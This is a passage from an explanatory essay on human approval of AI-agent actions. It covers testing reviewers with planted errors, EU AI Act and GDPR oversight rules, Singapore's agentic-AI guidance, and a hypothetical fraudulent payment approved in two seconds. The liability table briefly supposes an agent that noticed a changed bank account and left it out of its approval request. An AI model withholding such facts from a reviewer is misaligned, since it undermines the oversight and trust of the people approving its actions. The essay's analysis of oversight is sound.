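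Planting fewer errors would distort reviewers' behaviour less, but it would take longer to measure how many they catch. For an engineer who reviews 40 requests an hour, collecting 50 planted errors takes about 43 hours at a rate of 2.9% and 1,250 hours at a rate of 0.1%. A company with many reviewers could assign them at random to different rates. If reviewers who saw one planted error in 200 requests caught a much smaller share of the errors than those who saw one in 30, the company would know that its usual test overstated how well reviewers perform when harm is rare.

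## Legal duties and responsibility for an approved action

The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee certain AI systems, and data protection law restricts decisions in which no person takes a real part. Whether a one-word approval meets either standard depends on what the reviewer knew and could do before approving. A company that plants errors to test its reviewers can tell a regulator what share they catch, but European law does not require that figure.

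### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The table follows the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| Paragraph | What it requires | What it means for a one-word approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | A "yes" button is not enough if the reviewer can't judge the action |
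| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, even under foreseeable misuse | Approving without reading is arguably foreseeable |
| 3 | Measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context | A minor action can have a lighter check |
| 4(a) | Reviewers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | They need training before the request arrives |
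| 4(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | A written warning might be enough |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | The request has to make the action clear |
| 4(d) | They can disregard, override or reverse the output | "No" has to work |
| 4(e) | They can halt the system in a safe state | A way to refuse one request is not a stop button |
| 5 | In remote biometric identification, two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | One yes is not enough, unless an exception applies |

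Paragraph 4(b) requires very little. A vendor could put a sentence about automation bias in the manual, and reviewers who read it might still accept wrong recommendations. But paragraph 1 also applies, so a regulator could reject a system whose reviewers know about the bias and still miss most errors.

Whether an approval process is found to comply depends largely on how authorities test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. If the Act covered the database clean-up, the original request would do well on a checklist because it has a named reviewer, a way to refuse and a log, but it would probably fail an experiment with planted errors because it tells the engineer almost nothing about the records. Like the Pentagon's Directive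 3000.09, Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision.

The two-person rule applies to systems that recognise people at a distance, for example from camera footage. If each reviewer catches 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both, but a blurred photograph could mislead both reviewers. The second check isn't required in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

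These duties fall on organisations. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to design it for oversight and identify any measures that its customers must take. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer also has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if the system appears to present a risk. Neither article places a duty on the reviewer personally. A careless reviewer may break an employer's rules, but under the Act the employer is responsible for choosing and supporting that reviewer.

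None of this applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

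### When a person's involvement does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is one example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

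Having somebody click "approve" at the end does not by itself take a decision outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023 about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

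Later that year, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which the automated step and the human step took place in different companies. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

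The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally didn't have the information.

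The court did not specify how strong the score's influence must be. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement made no difference when bank staff nearly always followed the score. This reading fits the outcome, but the court did not examine how carefully the staff reviewed applications, and they might have checked each one and agreed with the score.

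If a recruiter rejects nearly everyone an AI agent marks as unsuitable, the agent's rating could therefore count as the decision, even though the recruiter approves each rejection. If European law applied to 1.2-second reviews like Cigna's, a company would also find it hard to present them as meaningful human involvement.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Legislators drafted both European laws before AI agents were widely used. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for organisations that deploy agents. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so companies are not legally required to follow it.

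In the January version, IMDA asked organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval. Its examples of irreversible actions were permanent deletions, outgoing messages and payments. It also recommended short, clear approval requests and regular audits of whether human oversight works, but did not explain how to do the audits.

Version 1.5, published in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, fills part of that gap. IMDA now suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Few rejections or changes and very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects. That would rule out one-word approval, but reviewers might paste in the same sentence every time. The framework recommends refusing the action by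 default if no supervisor can be reached.

One of its case studies describes Dayos, an automation company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not touch the riskiest 10%, which include security changes, so Dayos does not rely on approval where a mistake would do the most damage. The case study does not report how many mistakes engineers catch in the proposed fixes.

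### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, but the research suggests that they often can't. Green concludes that the rules provide little protection and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial tools, because officials can say that a human makes the final decision. The rules also shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

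Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would make it justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Records of how many planted errors reviewers catch would be such evidence. His claim that people often fail as reviewers has better support than his claim about legitimacy. To test the second claim, researchers would have to find out whether agencies adopt worse tools when a rule requires human oversight than they would without one.

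In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, after an accident, people can wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The term compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers, the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The idea does not excuse every operator, because some have the information, time and authority to prevent the harm and still fail to act.

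Defenders of human approval reply that a named approver has a reason to check. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

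Other results are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which telling people they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but giving them several ratings of each candidate instead of a single score did.

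Holding reviewers accountable may help some of them, but it can't give them information that a request leaves out. A named approver may also have reasons not to check a request. Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time shortages and productivity targets encourage routine acceptance.

Removing the approver may leave nobody answerable unless someone else is given that responsibility. An opinion article on the Norwegian site Digi.no notes that an AI system cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, so a person must, but that person does not have to be the one who approves each action. At the consulting firm PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, a "use case owner" confirms that an agent serves a legitimate business need, and the owner remains accountable for the agent's responsible use. Someone in that position can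 do far more about a badly designed approval process than an employee with ten seconds to answer. An answerable person is harder to find when agents from several companies interact. Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can cause failures beyond any single organisation's controls.

### A payment approved in two seconds

Suppose the small company is in the EU and has an agent that pays its suppliers. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails an invoice for €48,000 with a new account number. The agent writes to an employee: "The monthly invoice from your packaging supplier is due today. The payment is ready, just say the word." Two seconds later the employee types "yes", and the fraudster gets the money.

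A bank can probably treat a quickly approved payment as valid. Under EU payment law, authorisation depends on whether the payer consented in the agreed way, not on how long the payer thought about it.

Article 14 would probably not cover this agent even after December 2027, because paying suppliers is not one of the high-risk uses. The company should still record why it concluded this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that the classification depends on a system's purpose, function and actual use, so an agent that also assessed customers' creditworthiness would be classified differently. GDPR Article 22 would not apply either, since the payment is not a decision about an individual. Singapore's guidance would call for approval of the payment and treat a two-second response as a warning sign, but it has no legal force. Contracts, employment law and negligence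 rules would therefore largely determine who bears the loss, and they vary between countries.

In a dispute, each party could be asked for different evidence.

| Party | What would help its case | What would hurt its case |
|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | The request did not mention the new account, and nobody had explained how to check one | Instructions said to phone the supplier, and there was time to do so |
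| Deployer (the company) | The reviewer had training and authority to refuse, and records show that reviewers catch planted errors | Managers saw repeated two-second approvals and did nothing |
| Developer | Tests show that the agent flags changed accounts, and the manual states what it does not check | The agent detected the change, or received a warning from the bank, and left it out of the request |

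The company would need more than a chart showing who was in charge. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* identifies the lack of anything more as a common gap in companies' records of human oversight. It adds that how closely the person followed the instructions will matter if a system causes harm.

The employee approved the request in two seconds. It takes four to five seconds to read, so the employee can't have read it all, but even reading it twice would not have revealed the new account. The short decision time is therefore less damaging to the employee than it first appears. Blaming the employee alone would be an example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

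The judgement would change if the request had begun "New bank account: phone the supplier before paying". If the employee had few requests to handle that afternoon, approving this one in two seconds would be seriously careless. But if the employee had received 300 such warnings that day, a five-minute call for each would have taken 25 hours, and the company would have to explain how anyone could have followed its instructions.
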